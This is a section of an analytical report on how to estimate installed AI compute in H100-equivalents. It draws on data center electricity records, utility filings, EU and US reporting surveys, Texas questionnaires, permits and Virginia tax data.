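A signed contract alone doesn't make a queue reliable, as Britain's example shows. Every project in its queue for large electricity users already has a connection contract, which in Texas would put it well past the first stage. Ofgem, the energy regulator, reported that contracted demand grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. In early 2026 it reported about 140 proposed data centers totaling about 50 gigawatts, compared with a national peak demand of about 45 gigawatts.

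Britain's data center requests are about 1.1 times its peak demand, while those in Texas are nearly five times the state's peak. The two queues admit projects at different stages, so the ratios don't show that Texas will build more. British developers could also sign early without committing much money, and Ofgem has been considering tougher entry requirements for the same reason as Texas.

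## Converting electricity data into installed AI compute

A connection contract sets the most power a data center may draw. Meters and utility bills record what it actually used, which makes them a better guide to the chips already running. An analyst can convert that electricity into AI compute in six steps:

1. Take the electricity a group of data centers used in a year.
2. Divide by the 8,760 hours in a year to get their average power.
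3. Divide by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. This removes cooling and other overhead and leaves the IT power.
4. Multiply by the share of IT power that goes to AI.
5. Divide by the average power of one accelerator, including its share of the server, the network and supporting machines.
6. Multiply by the accelerator's value in H100-equivalents.

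The arithmetic is simple, but in the United States even the first number is hard to find.

### What US sales data show

Utilities report their electricity sales to the EIA by type of customer: residential, commercial, industrial or transportation, according to Grist, an environmental news outlet. The reported totals therefore combine a data center's purchases with those of shops, offices or factories. A bill in the Senate would direct the EIA to measure data centers' electricity use separately.

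Some states and utilities have better figures. An analysis for Oregon by the consultancy ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia found that data centers' share of the state's electricity use rose from about 3% in 2015 to about 23% in 2025. Data centers also accounted for about 96% of the growth in Oregon's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025, so the rise in total sales over that period is a fair estimate of the new data center load. This method would not work in a state where the population or heavy industry was also growing quickly.

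Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest electricity seller, estimated that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. The estimate comes from the company's own customer accounts, so it doesn't depend on the EIA's categories. But it covers only one utility and includes every kind of data center.

### Ireland's metered series

Ireland has a national series on data center electricity use based on meter readings, which the United States lacks. The Central Statistics Office (CSO) published the latest edition on July 7, 2026. Irish data centers used 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, 10% more than the year before. They accounted for 23% of the country's metered electricity, up from 5% in 2015.

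Meter readings don't show which customers are data centers. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) gets its readings from ESB Networks, which runs the local grid, and examined around 2.5 million meters for an early edition of its data center statistics, according to its *Background Notes*. The Irish Times' *Up to 82 data centres operating in Republic* (2023) reports that the CSO searched for the names and aliases of known data centers that used more than half a gigawatt-hour, and looked at customers above that level in certain business parks. The CSO also uses industry reports and checks what business the heaviest users are in.

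Half a gigawatt-hour a year is an average of 57 kilowatts, less than half the power draw of the Nvidia rack that Bloomberg traced to Shanghai. Any sizable AI site uses well above that. A company that runs servers in the basement of its own office could still be missed, because its meter would show mostly office use.

Irish data centers' electricity use grew 31% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 10% in each of the next two years, much more slowly than AI compute grew worldwide. Either Ireland received a small share of the new accelerators, or AI equipment replaced older servers without adding much to the total, but we can't tell which from metered electricity use alone.

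### The Harvard-led estimate of 82 terawatt-hours

Researchers in the United States lack national meter data, so they have to estimate data centers' electricity use from the buildings. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, *Nature Sustainability*, November 16, 2026), a Harvard-led study, covered 403 sites that operated between May 2024 and April 2025.

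The researchers bought a list of 675 hyperscale data centers from Baxtel, a commercial data provider. They matched the addresses to building footprints on OpenStreetMap, a public map, and checked satellite and aerial images for large uniform buildings and electrical equipment. They could confirm the building and its size for 403 sites. Baxtel had power capacities for 397 of them, and the researchers estimated the other six with a statistical model based on building size, climate and grid region. Leaving out those six changes the electricity total by about 1%.

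The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, including cooling. Guidi and colleagues multiplied each site's capacity by 8,760 hours and by a load factor, the average share of capacity in use:

| Load factor | Electricity use (TWh) |
|---|---|
| 0.48 | 67.7 |
| 0.58 (central case) | 81.8 |
| 0.663 | 93.5 |
| 0.70 | 98.6 |

The 0.663 comes from server data compiled by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory. Hyperscale servers run at full power 48.8% of the time and draw 34.2% of full power when idle, so their average draw is 0.488 + 0.512 × 0.342 = 0.663 of full power. A whole building should have a lower factor, because operators size electrical equipment for the hottest days and for future expansion. The researchers therefore preferred 0.58. A separate check based on regional PUEs gave 0.59 if operators build in 30% spare capacity, and 0.64 if they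 build in 20%.

This estimate doesn't use metered electricity data. The range of 68 to 99 terawatt-hours reflects uncertainty about how close to full capacity the sites run, but not about sites that the researchers couldn't confirm. The figures are also old for such a fast-growing industry. Guidi told CBS News, for *Largest data centers in the U.S*, that the country now has more than twice as many large facilities.

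The study's estimate can be checked in Virginia, where its 142 sites used 21.4 terawatt-hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*. Grist calculates that this is 15.5% of the electricity sold in the state in 2024, just over half of Dominion's 28%. But Dominion's figure is a share of only its own sales. If Dominion sold two-thirds of the state's electricity (an illustrative assumption), its data center customers would account for about 19% of the state total, and data centers that buy from other utilities would add to that.

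The remaining gap could arise because Dominion counts smaller data centers that the study left out, and because its figure is for a later period in a growing market. The sites may also have a higher load factor than the study assumed. A load factor of 0.70 would raise the study's figure from 15.5% to 18.7%. The gap is smaller in Oregon, where the study's figure is 18.6% of sales and the state's is about 23%.

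The best-known national estimate also comes from Berkeley Lab, whose 2024 report put US data centers' use at 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. For 2024, Columbia Business School gives 180 terawatt-hours, and Guidi and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency figure of about 200. By the agency's figures, hyperscale sites used about 120 terawatt-hours, so the 403 sites' use would be about two-thirds of that.

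Berkeley Lab calculated its estimate of 176 terawatt-hours by working out how much electricity installed servers need, using the market research firm IDC's data on those servers. Converting the estimate back into chips would only recover IDC's data, with some error added at each step. Electricity data is an independent source on AI compute only when it comes from meters or bills.

### From terawatt-hours to accelerators

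For the 403 sites, the second step gives:

82,000 gigawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 9.4 gigawatts

PUE is fairly well known. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses the Berkeley Lab report's 2023 averages of 1.43 for all US data centers and 1.14 for specialized AI sites. Guidi and colleagues use regional values from 1.18 on the West Coast to 1.42 in Texas. Weighted by each region's electricity use, these average about 1.29, which leaves 7.3 gigawatts for computing equipment. A PUE of 1.14 would raise that figure by 13%, and 1.43 would lower it by 10%.

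The AI share is the least known term. Operators don't publish how much of each site serves AI, and the Harvard-led study doesn't separate it. PBS reported on a United Nations University study that attributed about 20% of data centers' energy use to AI and projected 40% by 2030. The 20% is for all data centers, and the share at hyperscale sites may be higher because AI companies rent or build there. The calculation below uses 20% as its low case and the 40% projected for 2030 as its high case, but the true share could be outside this range.

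The power attributed to each accelerator depends on how much other equipment the analyst includes. The H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a stress test in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) confirmed this, measuring an average peak of 696 watts. A server with eight H100s draws up to 8.5 kilowatts, or 1.06 kilowatts per chip, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* multiplies the chip's rating by 2.03 to cover processors, network switches and storage, which gives 1.42 kilowatts per chip.

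Planning figures from Meta support the higher value. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues calculate in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) that a 150-megawatt site could hold 108,000 H100s with their network and support servers, or 1.39 kilowatts per H100.

These are all peak values, while the 9.4 gigawatts is a yearly average. Dividing the average by a peak value would undercount the chips, because each chip draws less than its maximum for part of the year. In models that Guidi and colleagues cite, AI training sites draw about 62% to 75% of capacity on average. At 70%, an H100 that needs 1.42 kilowatts at its peak averages about 1 kilowatt.

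The results, in millions of H100e, are:

| AI share of IT power | H100s at 1.42 kW | H100s at 1.06 kW | GB200s at 1.74 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 40% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 |

The last column assumes that every accelerator is a GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That is unrealistic for these sites because GB200s only began to reach data centers toward the end of the study period. With only H100s, the estimates still range from 1.5 million to 3.9 million. Doubling the AI share doubles the result, and using 1.06 kilowatts instead of 1.42 raises it by about a third. Using the low or high end of the study's range of 68 to 99 terawatt-hours would lower every figure in the table by 17% or raise it by 21%.

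For these sites, the electricity step is unnecessary, because the study's energy figures come from multiplying capacity by 0.58. An analyst could start from the capacity itself, which is 403 × 39.9 megawatts, or about 16.1 gigawatts. With a PUE of 1.29, an AI share of 30% and 1.39 kilowatts per chip, that would support about 2.7 million H100s. Starting from electricity gives 2.2 million under the same assumptions. The estimates differ because the study assumed that sites run at 58% of capacity, while the conversion assumed 70% for AI equipment. Both could be right if AI servers are busier than other servers, but the data don't show whether they are.

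Ireland's figure is measured, which removes the error in the first step. Its 7,663 gigawatt-hours equal an average draw of 0.87 gigawatts. A PUE of 1.18, the study's value for mild coastal climates, leaves 0.74 gigawatts of IT power. At 1.39 kilowatts per chip and a 70% load, an AI share of 20% to 40% gives about 150,000 to 300,000 H100e. Narrowing that range would require a separate record of what the servers do or which chips they contain, not better meters.

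### Why newer chips break a fixed ratio

It is tempting to replace the last steps with a single number of H100e per megawatt. The number depends on the generation of chips:

| Chip | Chips per megawatt of IT power | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1,230 | 0.32 | 390 |
| H100 | 720 | 1 | 720 |
| GB200 | 570 | 2.4 | 1,380 |

The A100 row applies the 2.03 multiplier to the chip's rated 400 watts. The other two rows use Meta's plans for its 150-megawatt site, which could hold 86,000 GB200s. Meta's 2.4 is a projection of training speed, close to the 2.27 given by the Blackwell B200's peak rating. Assuming H100s would underestimate the compute of a site full of GB200s by nearly half and overestimate that of a site full of A100s by more than 80%.

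A company can therefore nearly double a site's compute by replacing H100s with GB200s, and its electricity bill would barely change. The analyst also has to update the ratio every year as old chips leave and new ones arrive, which requires sales or shipment data because electricity data doesn't show the mix of chips.

The number of chips a site can power also depends on the power limit the operator sets for each chip. A GB200 can draw up to 1,200 watts, but Meta planned for 960, which would slow each chip a little and let more chips fit within the same power supply. At 1,200 watts, the site would have held about 74,000 chips instead of 86,000, and its total computing speed would have been about 10% lower. Other limits, such as the number of network connections, reduced the actual number to about 83,000. After measuring the installed racks, Meta raised the limit to 1,020 watts. These settings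 would not appear in a connection contract or on a power bill.

A meter can also record electricity that does no useful computing. When thousands of chips train one model, they pause together to exchange data, and the site's power demand swings up and down. To protect the grid and its own equipment, Meta tested software that runs meaningless calculations on the chips during the pauses. These calculations can use nearly 800 watts per chip. Steadier demand makes the load factor easier to guess, which helps in counting installed chips, but the extra electricity adds error to estimates of how much AI work a site performs.

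### What utility filings add

Utilities give regulators and grid operators more detail than they publish in their sales figures. In September 2025 PJM posted Dominion Energy Virginia's *2025 20-Year Data Center Forecast*, which projected data centers' billing demand at 4.2 gigawatts that year. Billing demand is the level of power on which a utility bases part of a customer's charge, usually close to the customer's highest use in the month.

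Billing demand is close to peak demand, so converting it requires no load factor. Assuming the study's PUE of 1.32 for the PJM region, Meta's 1.39 kilowatts per chip, and an AI share of 20% to 40%, Dominion's territory has about 460,000 to 920,000 H100e if all the accelerators are H100s. However, some contracts charge customers for a minimum level of power that they may not reach, which would make billing demand higher than their actual peak.

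The filing also shows that demand is concentrated, with seven of Dominion's 54 data center customers accounting for 72% of it in the year to date. Applied to the 4.2 gigawatts, that is an average of about 430 megawatts for each of the seven and about 25 megawatts for each of the other 47. The public version of the filing doesn't name the seven, but a regulator who knew what they run in their buildings could replace the guess about the AI share with a much firmer estimate.

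Filings can also explain a jump in the data. Dominion expected unusually fast growth in sales and demand in 2026 because new transmission lines would end a temporary shortage of grid capacity in Loudoun County, the center of Virginia's data center industry. Some of that growth would come from buildings that were already waiting for power, so an analyst who relied on the sales figures alone would date the data center expansion too late.

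### On-site power plants

A data center that generates its own electricity may not appear in a utility's sales data. Grist reported that, as of June 2026, gas generators with a capacity of about 2 gigawatts powered four US data centers, including xAI's sites in Memphis. That is a fifth of the combined average power of the 403 sites in the Harvard-led study.

The share of AI compute could be much larger, because such sites can consist almost entirely of accelerators. If the generators ran at full capacity, all the IT power went to AI and the PUE was 1.14, they could power about 1.3 million H100s, or GB200s worth 2.4 million H100e, compared with 2.2 million in the middle case for all 403 sites. The real figure is lower because operators keep some generators in reserve, but the compute at four sites could still equal a large part of the national estimate.

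Ireland's series has the same gap because it covers only meters connected to the mains network, according to the notes to the CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025*. A data center that moved part of its load to its own gas plant would appear to use less electricity.

Developers have proposed 143 gigawatts of gas plants for data centers in the United States, according to the Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group cited by Grist. Many may never go ahead, and only about two dozen of the 74 proposals had Clean Air Act construction permits. West Virginia has more than 15 gigawatts of the proposed capacity, second only to Texas, but none of the study's 403 sites. If developers build even a tenth of the capacity proposed there, the state could gain several hundred thousand accelerators with little change in its utilities' sales.

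## Energy reports that data centers file themselves

Utility sales data leave out the electricity a data center generates for itself, but the operator knows the figure and a government can ask for it. The operator also knows how much of the electricity goes to servers and may know which servers contain accelerators. The European Union has collected yearly reports from data centers since 2024. Texas sent developers a questionnaire in 2026, and the EIA wants to start a national US survey in 2027.

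Other sources rarely separate data centers' electricity use from other use. A connection request gives only a site's peak demand. *Information Is Power*, a paper by Maksimov for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that most big technology companies publish one electricity total for the whole company. Amazon's total could include warehouses and grocery stores. The paper cites a 2024 study of thirteen large operators of AI data centers, which found that only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' use separately from the rest of the company's.

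The EIA grew out of a similar problem. During the 1973 oil embargo, the US government relied on figures that energy companies supplied voluntarily, and a witness told Congress that nobody could give a "credible, objective analysis" of the crisis. Congress then gave federal agencies more power to collect energy data. Maksimov wants Congress to order a compulsory survey of data centers too. The comparison with oil is limited because a barrel is much the same in every company's report, while a megawatt-hour can run an email server or train an AI model.

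Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked the EIA for a compulsory annual survey in March 2026. Seven technology companies had just promised to "build, bring, or buy" the new power supply they need, according to the senators' letter (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). Nobody can check that promise without knowing how much electricity the companies' data centers use.

### The European database

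EU rules require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report to a European database by May 15 each year, generally for the previous calendar year, according to The National Law Review (2026). Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The threshold leaves out very little AI compute, because 500 kilowatts could power only about 360 H100s at the 720 H100s per megawatt in Meta's plans.

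Operators report a site's installed IT power, floor area, total energy use, IT energy use, water use, waste heat and renewable energy. The IT figures are the most useful for estimating compute, because an official who can see them doesn't have to assume a PUE. The official would still have to find out what the equipment is, since a site full of accelerators and one that only hosts websites can report the same IT energy.

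The EU also collects a figure for the combined capacity of a site's servers, but it isn't a good measure of AI compute because it builds on scores from a standard test of processors, memory and storage that wasn't designed for accelerators. An official could still use it as a clue, since a site with high IT energy use and low reported server capacity probably has many accelerators. However, the site might just have old, inefficient servers, or its operator might have filled in the form badly.

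Many operators can't describe the servers in their buildings. A colocation data center rents space and power to tenants that bring their own equipment. The operator can meter each tenant's electricity, but it learns what the tenant has installed only if the tenant discloses it.

Estimating how many operators fail to report requires an independent list of data centers. Ireland's CSO compiles one from meter readings. A site at the reporting threshold of 500 kilowatts of IT equipment would use about 4.4 gigawatt-hours a year at full load, almost nine times the level above which the CSO looks for data centers. The CSO's list should therefore include nearly every Irish site that has to report, and comparing it with the European database would show which operators had not reported.

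On September 21, 2026, the European Commission proposed a rating scheme that would use the reports to make some information about individual sites public. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object but could not amend the text. If the scheme takes effect, the database will generate the first labels by August 15, 2027. A site with a PUE of 1.15 or less would get an A, and one above 1.9 would get a G. The label would also rate water use on a similar scale and cover clean energy and waste heat. Operators would have to show their label to anyone who asks, while other information about the site would stay confidential.

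These grades measure efficiency, so a small site can have the same grade as one a hundred times its size. Someone who already has a site's electricity use or connection capacity could use the label to replace a regional average PUE with the site's own. That would remove an error of perhaps 10%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the AI share.

Two of the proposed changes would make the reports harder to use for estimating compute. Operators would no longer report data traffic, which might have helped identify AI training because a training cluster moves most of its data inside the building and probably sends little outside per megawatt-hour it uses. The Commission also wants operators to measure IT energy closer to the equipment. If a site uses 100 units of energy and the current method counts 80 as IT energy, its PUE is 1.25. If 4 of those 80 units are lost on the way to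 the servers, the new method gives a PUE of 1.32, although nothing at the site has changed. An analyst comparing the two years would think the site had become less efficient.

The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until December 14, 2026. If it sets them, operators close to the limit would have a financial reason to report a low PUE. Sites under construction may already submit projections voluntarily under the rating proposal, so anyone adding up the database would have to separate them from operating sites.

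### The EIA's pilots and Form EIA-872

The EIA launched three voluntary pilots on March 25, 2026, with online surveys in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA 2026). It identified 196 companies that operated data centers in these areas and asked each to report on at least one site. The answers can't be added up to a regional total, because a company with twenty sites might describe only one of them.

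The topics included annual electricity use, on-site generation, floor area, year of construction, cooling, PUE and "server metrics", according to a letter to Warren from the agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey (EIA (2026)). Each site received only some of the questions. The question about on-site generation would fill a gap in the utility data. Abbey did not define "server metrics", which could mean anything from the number of servers to their average workload. The agency also asked for the type of data center, but the answers might separate cloud companies from landlords rather than AI sites from others.

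Abbey planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by September 30. He wrote that the results would not be official statistics, although the agency could use them in research reports.

In 2024 the EIA began to survey cryptocurrency miners under an emergency authorization, without a full review. The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued, arguing among other things that some questions sought proprietary data. The EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had collected, according to Utility Dive. Companies would probably raise the same objection to a question about the number and model of their accelerators.

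On November 27, 2026, the EIA proposed Form EIA-872, an annual survey of US data centers with an IT design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. The agency expects about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the form then needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The EIA intends to run the first survey in 2027, covering energy use in 2026.

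The definition of a data center is broad enough to include a clearly separate section of a larger building, and a campus whose buildings share power and cooling also has to report, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), an article from a Taiwanese news outlet. A bank's large server room in an office tower could therefore count, but Ireland's meter-based series might miss it.

The EIA left open in the notice whether operators would have to answer. Abbey had told Warren in April that the pilots were a step toward a mandatory national survey, so a mandatory form seems likely. If answering were voluntary and the response rate matched the 9 in 50 of the agency's earlier pilot, 1,400 data centers would send only about 250 replies, and the operators that chose to reply might not be typical.

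The EIA did not list the questions, and its notice mentions only "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics". The agency estimates that respondents would spend 12,200 hours on the form in total, or about 8.7 hours each, at a cost of roughly $830 per response. That is enough time for a detailed questionnaire, but the EIA has not announced a question about accelerators, and questions about cooling and backup power could easily fill the time.

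It is also unclear whether the 1,400 respondents are all the eligible data centers or a sample. A sample can give a good national total only if it includes the largest sites. Where demand is as concentrated as in Dominion's territory, leaving out one or two large customers could badly distort the result.

The data will be old when they are published. If the EIA published figures for 2026 at the end of 2027, more than half of all AI compute could be newer than the period the survey covered. Because the law protects individual answers, the EIA would publish only aggregates, so outsiders could not update the figures site by site.

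### The new federal law and other proposals

Section 2114 of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act deals with reporting on data center load. The House passed the act by 249 votes to 176 on December 1, 2026, after the Senate had approved it in November, according to RTTNews' *Congress Passes Key Energy And Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). President Trump signed it two days after the House vote (The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026)).

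商傳媒 reports that the act requires the EIA to revise Form 861 to cover computing sites. Utilities fill in this form, and the EIA uses it to produce its sales figures by type of customer. Data centers would therefore appear in national sales data without filing anything themselves.

According to The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), the Senate's September 30 version covered customers whose main purpose is to house computing, networking or storage equipment, including for AI, cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining. It excluded equipment that only supports another business. If the EIA puts all the covered customers in a single category, the sales figures will show how much electricity computing uses but not AI's share.

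The utility form could be used to check the survey. If data centers in a state reported using 30 terawatt-hours and utilities reported selling them 25, on-site generation could explain the difference. If utilities reported selling more than data centers reported using, some data centers had probably not responded to the survey. The comparison would work only if both forms covered the same kinds of site, and a server room in an office tower might be covered by one and not the other.

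Two bills in Congress would go further. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026) describes the Data Center Oversight Act, under which the EIA would collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centers, including who owns them. Companies that failed to report could be fined up to $1 million a day. The other bill, H.R. 9183, would require yearly reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from sites above 50 megawatts that house infrastructure for training or running AI models, according to *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Filing would show that a site has AI equipment, which no existing form is known to require. If the site also did other computing, the share used for AI would still be unknown.

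Grid reliability rules might also help show how data centers use their compute. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets technical standards for the grid, has proposed standards for data centers of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more, 商傳媒 reports. Maksimov argues that regulating large sites in this way would give grid operators real-time consumption data. An engineer might be able to use that data to tell training, which causes sharp swings in power use, from running finished models, which causes a steadier load that follows users' daily habits. This might not work if the data center's operator smooths its demand, as Meta has tried to do.

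### The Texas questionnaire

Texas got far more replies than the EIA's early pilot. ERCOT sent more than 250 questions to the developers of over 400 data center projects, and 95% responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*. Developers had a strong reason to respond, because ERCOT had paused new connections for the audit and they needed its approval to switch on. The EIA's pilots offered operators nothing for responding.

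The questions covered energy and water, tax breaks, the effects on nearby communities and the resources each project would need. KEDT mentions no questions about chips. Many of the projects are not yet running, so the answers about their energy use are plans. The audit should therefore give a good picture of what developers intend to build in Texas but a poor one of the compute already there.

ERCOT first promised to publish only combined results. It then asked developers for permission to publish each project's energy use, water use, noise levels and coordinates. By December 3, 2026, six projects (about 1.5%) had agreed. ERCOT thought developers were reluctant to give exact locations, so it will publish the county instead. Developers can't choose which of the other answers to release.

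Dropping the coordinates makes it harder to match an answer with a building permit or a satellite image, although the only large campus in a county would still be easy to identify. ERCOT is due to present the audit to the state's utility commission on December 17 and plans to publish the answers of willing developers in January. It will not name the others. Developers whose projects use modest amounts of water and have quiet equipment have the least reason to refuse publication, so the published group may not represent the rest.

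### Which forms could reveal AI compute

| | EU database | EIA pilots, 2026 | Proposed Form EIA-872 | Texas audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Sites with at least 500 kW of IT power | 196 companies asked, at least one site each | Sites with at least 1 MW of IT capacity | Developers of over 400 projects |
| Pressure to answer | Legal duty | None, voluntary | Not yet settled | Developers need ERCOT's approval to connect |
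| Site's electricity use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, often planned |
| Energy used by IT equipment | Yes | Can be worked out from PUE | Not announced | Not announced |
| Servers | Capacity score | "Server metrics", undefined | Not announced | Not announced |
| Accelerators | No | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Public information | Totals; site labels proposed for 2027 | Possible research reports | National statistics | Combined results; single projects by consent |

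The EU database is the most useful of the four for an official who can see individual filings, because reporting is compulsory and IT figures are listed separately. The official could rank sites by IT energy, look up the operators of the largest ones and ask them about their hardware. An outsider with only country totals would still have to guess the AI share, as in Ireland.

Maksimov proposes that operators report electricity separately for training and for inference, which means running finished models. This would help grid planners, but a cloud company that rents out accelerators by the hour may not know whether a customer is using them for training or inference. The company does know which of its servers contain accelerators, so it could more easily report the electricity those servers use. That figure would almost completely determine AI's share of a data center's electricity use. If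 operators also listed the number and model of their accelerators, an analyst could estimate compute without the electricity figures.

The EIA could still add either question to Form EIA-872. The list of models would be more useful, but asking for it is more likely to provoke a lawsuit like the one the cryptocurrency miners filed. Electricity use by accelerated servers reveals less about a company's purchases and fits more naturally in an energy survey.

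## Building permits, air permits and local tax files

A data center's developer needs permits from local and state offices long before the site can appear in an energy survey. Once it opens, some counties tax the building and the machines inside it every year. The permit and tax files usually cover a single address, and they can show how large a site is, when it opened, how much power it can use and roughly how much its occupants spent on equipment.

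### What permits and building assessments contain

A building permit gives the floor area and construction dates. The air permit for the backup diesel generators gives at least the number of generators and the capacity of each, according to *Methodology*, Epoch AI's explanation of how it estimates the size of AI data centers. Gas turbines need an air permit too. Applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the facility's owner.

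Prince William County in northern Virginia had 55 completed data centers in 2025, and its tax assessors value the fully equipped ones mainly by their power capacity. If an owner doesn't report the capacity, the assessors look for it in the building plans, count the backup generators or check state environmental files, according to the county's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026). If they still can't find it, they assume 175 watts per square foot.

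Judging by the county's own figures, floor area gives only a rough estimate of power. The buildings that opened in 2025 added 437 megawatts on almost 4 million square feet, or about 110 watts per square foot. The standard assumption about power per square foot would have given 698 megawatts, 60% too high. Older buildings also gained 184 megawatts through power upgrades, which an analyst who tracked only floor area would have missed.

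A building's assessed value is a better clue to its capacity. Prince William County's fully equipped data centers were assessed at $15.5 billion and had a capacity of 1,483 megawatts, or about $10.5 million per megawatt. At that rate, a similar building assessed at $1 billion would have a capacity of nearly 100 megawatts. This method fails for a "powered shell", a building that a tenant fits out with its own power and cooling equipment. The county leaves that equipment out of the building's value, so shells are assessed at only about $2.2 million per megawatt.

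### From generators to IT capacity

An analyst can estimate a site's IT capacity from its air permit in three steps:

IT capacity = number of generators × rating ÷ redundancy ÷ peak PUE

Redundancy is the ratio of installed backup power to the power the site needs. *Taxation of Data Centers* (Williams and Rivard, 2023), a presentation by two officials in Loudoun County's tax office, lists 1.5 times and double redundancy among the usual features of data centers. Peak PUE is a facility's total power capacity divided by its IT capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscale companies such as Google and 1.4 for other operators.

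Suppose a permit lists 70 generators of 3 megawatts each, for a total of 210 megawatts:

| Assumption about backup power | Site's peak demand (MW) | IT capacity at PUE 1.2 (MW) | IT capacity at PUE 1.4 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double redundancy | 105 | 88 | 75 |
| 1.5 times redundancy | 140 | 117 | 100 |
| No spare units | 210 | 175 | 150 |
| Generators cover half the site | 420 | 350 | 300 |

The same 70 generators could belong to a site with 75 megawatts of IT capacity or one with 350. The estimate depends far less on the assumed PUE than on what the generators are for. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, and increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. One possible reason is that a company training a model can save its progress and restart after a power cut, while a bank's website has to stay up. The generator method is therefore least reliable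 for the largest AI data centers, which matter most to a count of AI compute.

Turbines need different treatment because they may be the main power supply. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle is building for OpenAI, has gas turbines and grid substations. Adding the two capacities could count the same servers twice.

### A Google building in Omaha

Cooling equipment gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on how much backup power the operator wanted. For one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, a permit document states that the cooling towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat:

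144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

Epoch AI also estimated the cooling capacity from a satellite image. It counted seven towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 meters across and arrived at 210.5 megawatts. Epoch AI had adjusted its cooling model to fit known cases, so the match is less impressive than it looks. It has the true cooling capacity for only two sites. Where it had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results ranged from 77% to 118% of that figure.

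A site's cooling capacity lies between its IT capacity and its total power, since power supplies and lights also give off heat. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the Omaha building's IT capacity is between 176 and 212 megawatts. If one of the seven cooling towers is a spare, the range is 151 to 181 megawatts.

Researchers could then check the result against the air permit. A building with 151 to 212 megawatts of IT capacity would need about 180 to 255 megawatts of backup power to run through an outage, or 60 to 85 generators of 3 megawatts each, before any spares. A permit for only 30 generators would suggest that Google had chosen partial backup or that the building was not yet full.

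Neither document identifies the chips. If the building held only H100s, at the 720 per megawatt in Meta's plans, the low end of the range would be about 110,000 H100e. If it held only GB200s, the high end would be about 290,000. Google mostly installs its own TPUs, so Epoch AI infers the chip model from a building's opening date and from its own estimates of which chips Google owned at the time.

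Epoch AI's six estimates of total power per building at Abilene range from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some come from direct reports and others from its models of cooling and chips. Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts. Dividing that by a PUE of 1.4 gives 105 megawatts, so the 103 megawatts per building in Epoch AI's count of Oracle's deliveries is probably IT capacity alone.

Permits and images also lead to different errors. A permit describes a plan, which can change, as when Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. An image shows what is there, but analysts can misread it. Epoch AI at first mistook Fairwater's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size. An equipment list in a permit file would have prevented that error.

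### Virginia's state tax records

Power capacity limits how many chips a building can run, while tax records contain what companies spent. Virginia exempts large data center operators and their tenants from sales tax on computer equipment. To qualify, an operator generally must invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs, according to Mondaq's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. It must also file a yearly report.

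The operators reported buying $21.7 billion of exempt equipment and software in fiscal year 2024 and $33.2 billion in 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). These totals cover each year's purchases at the price paid, without depreciation. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of AI data center IT capacity, so $33.2 billion would pay for at most 1.3 gigawatts.

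The true amount must be lower, because the exemption also covers ordinary servers, software, chillers and generators. Purchases that replace old machines count too, so the stock grew by less than companies bought. The state did not check the figures, and the law forbids it to publish anything that could identify a business.

A newer Virginia tax could improve the electricity data. Since July 2026 the state has charged data centers $0.011 per kilowatt-hour, according to National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). The tax also covers electricity that a site generates for itself, which utility sales data omit. Dividing the revenue by the rate gives consumption, so $20 million in a month would mean about 1.8 terawatt-hours.

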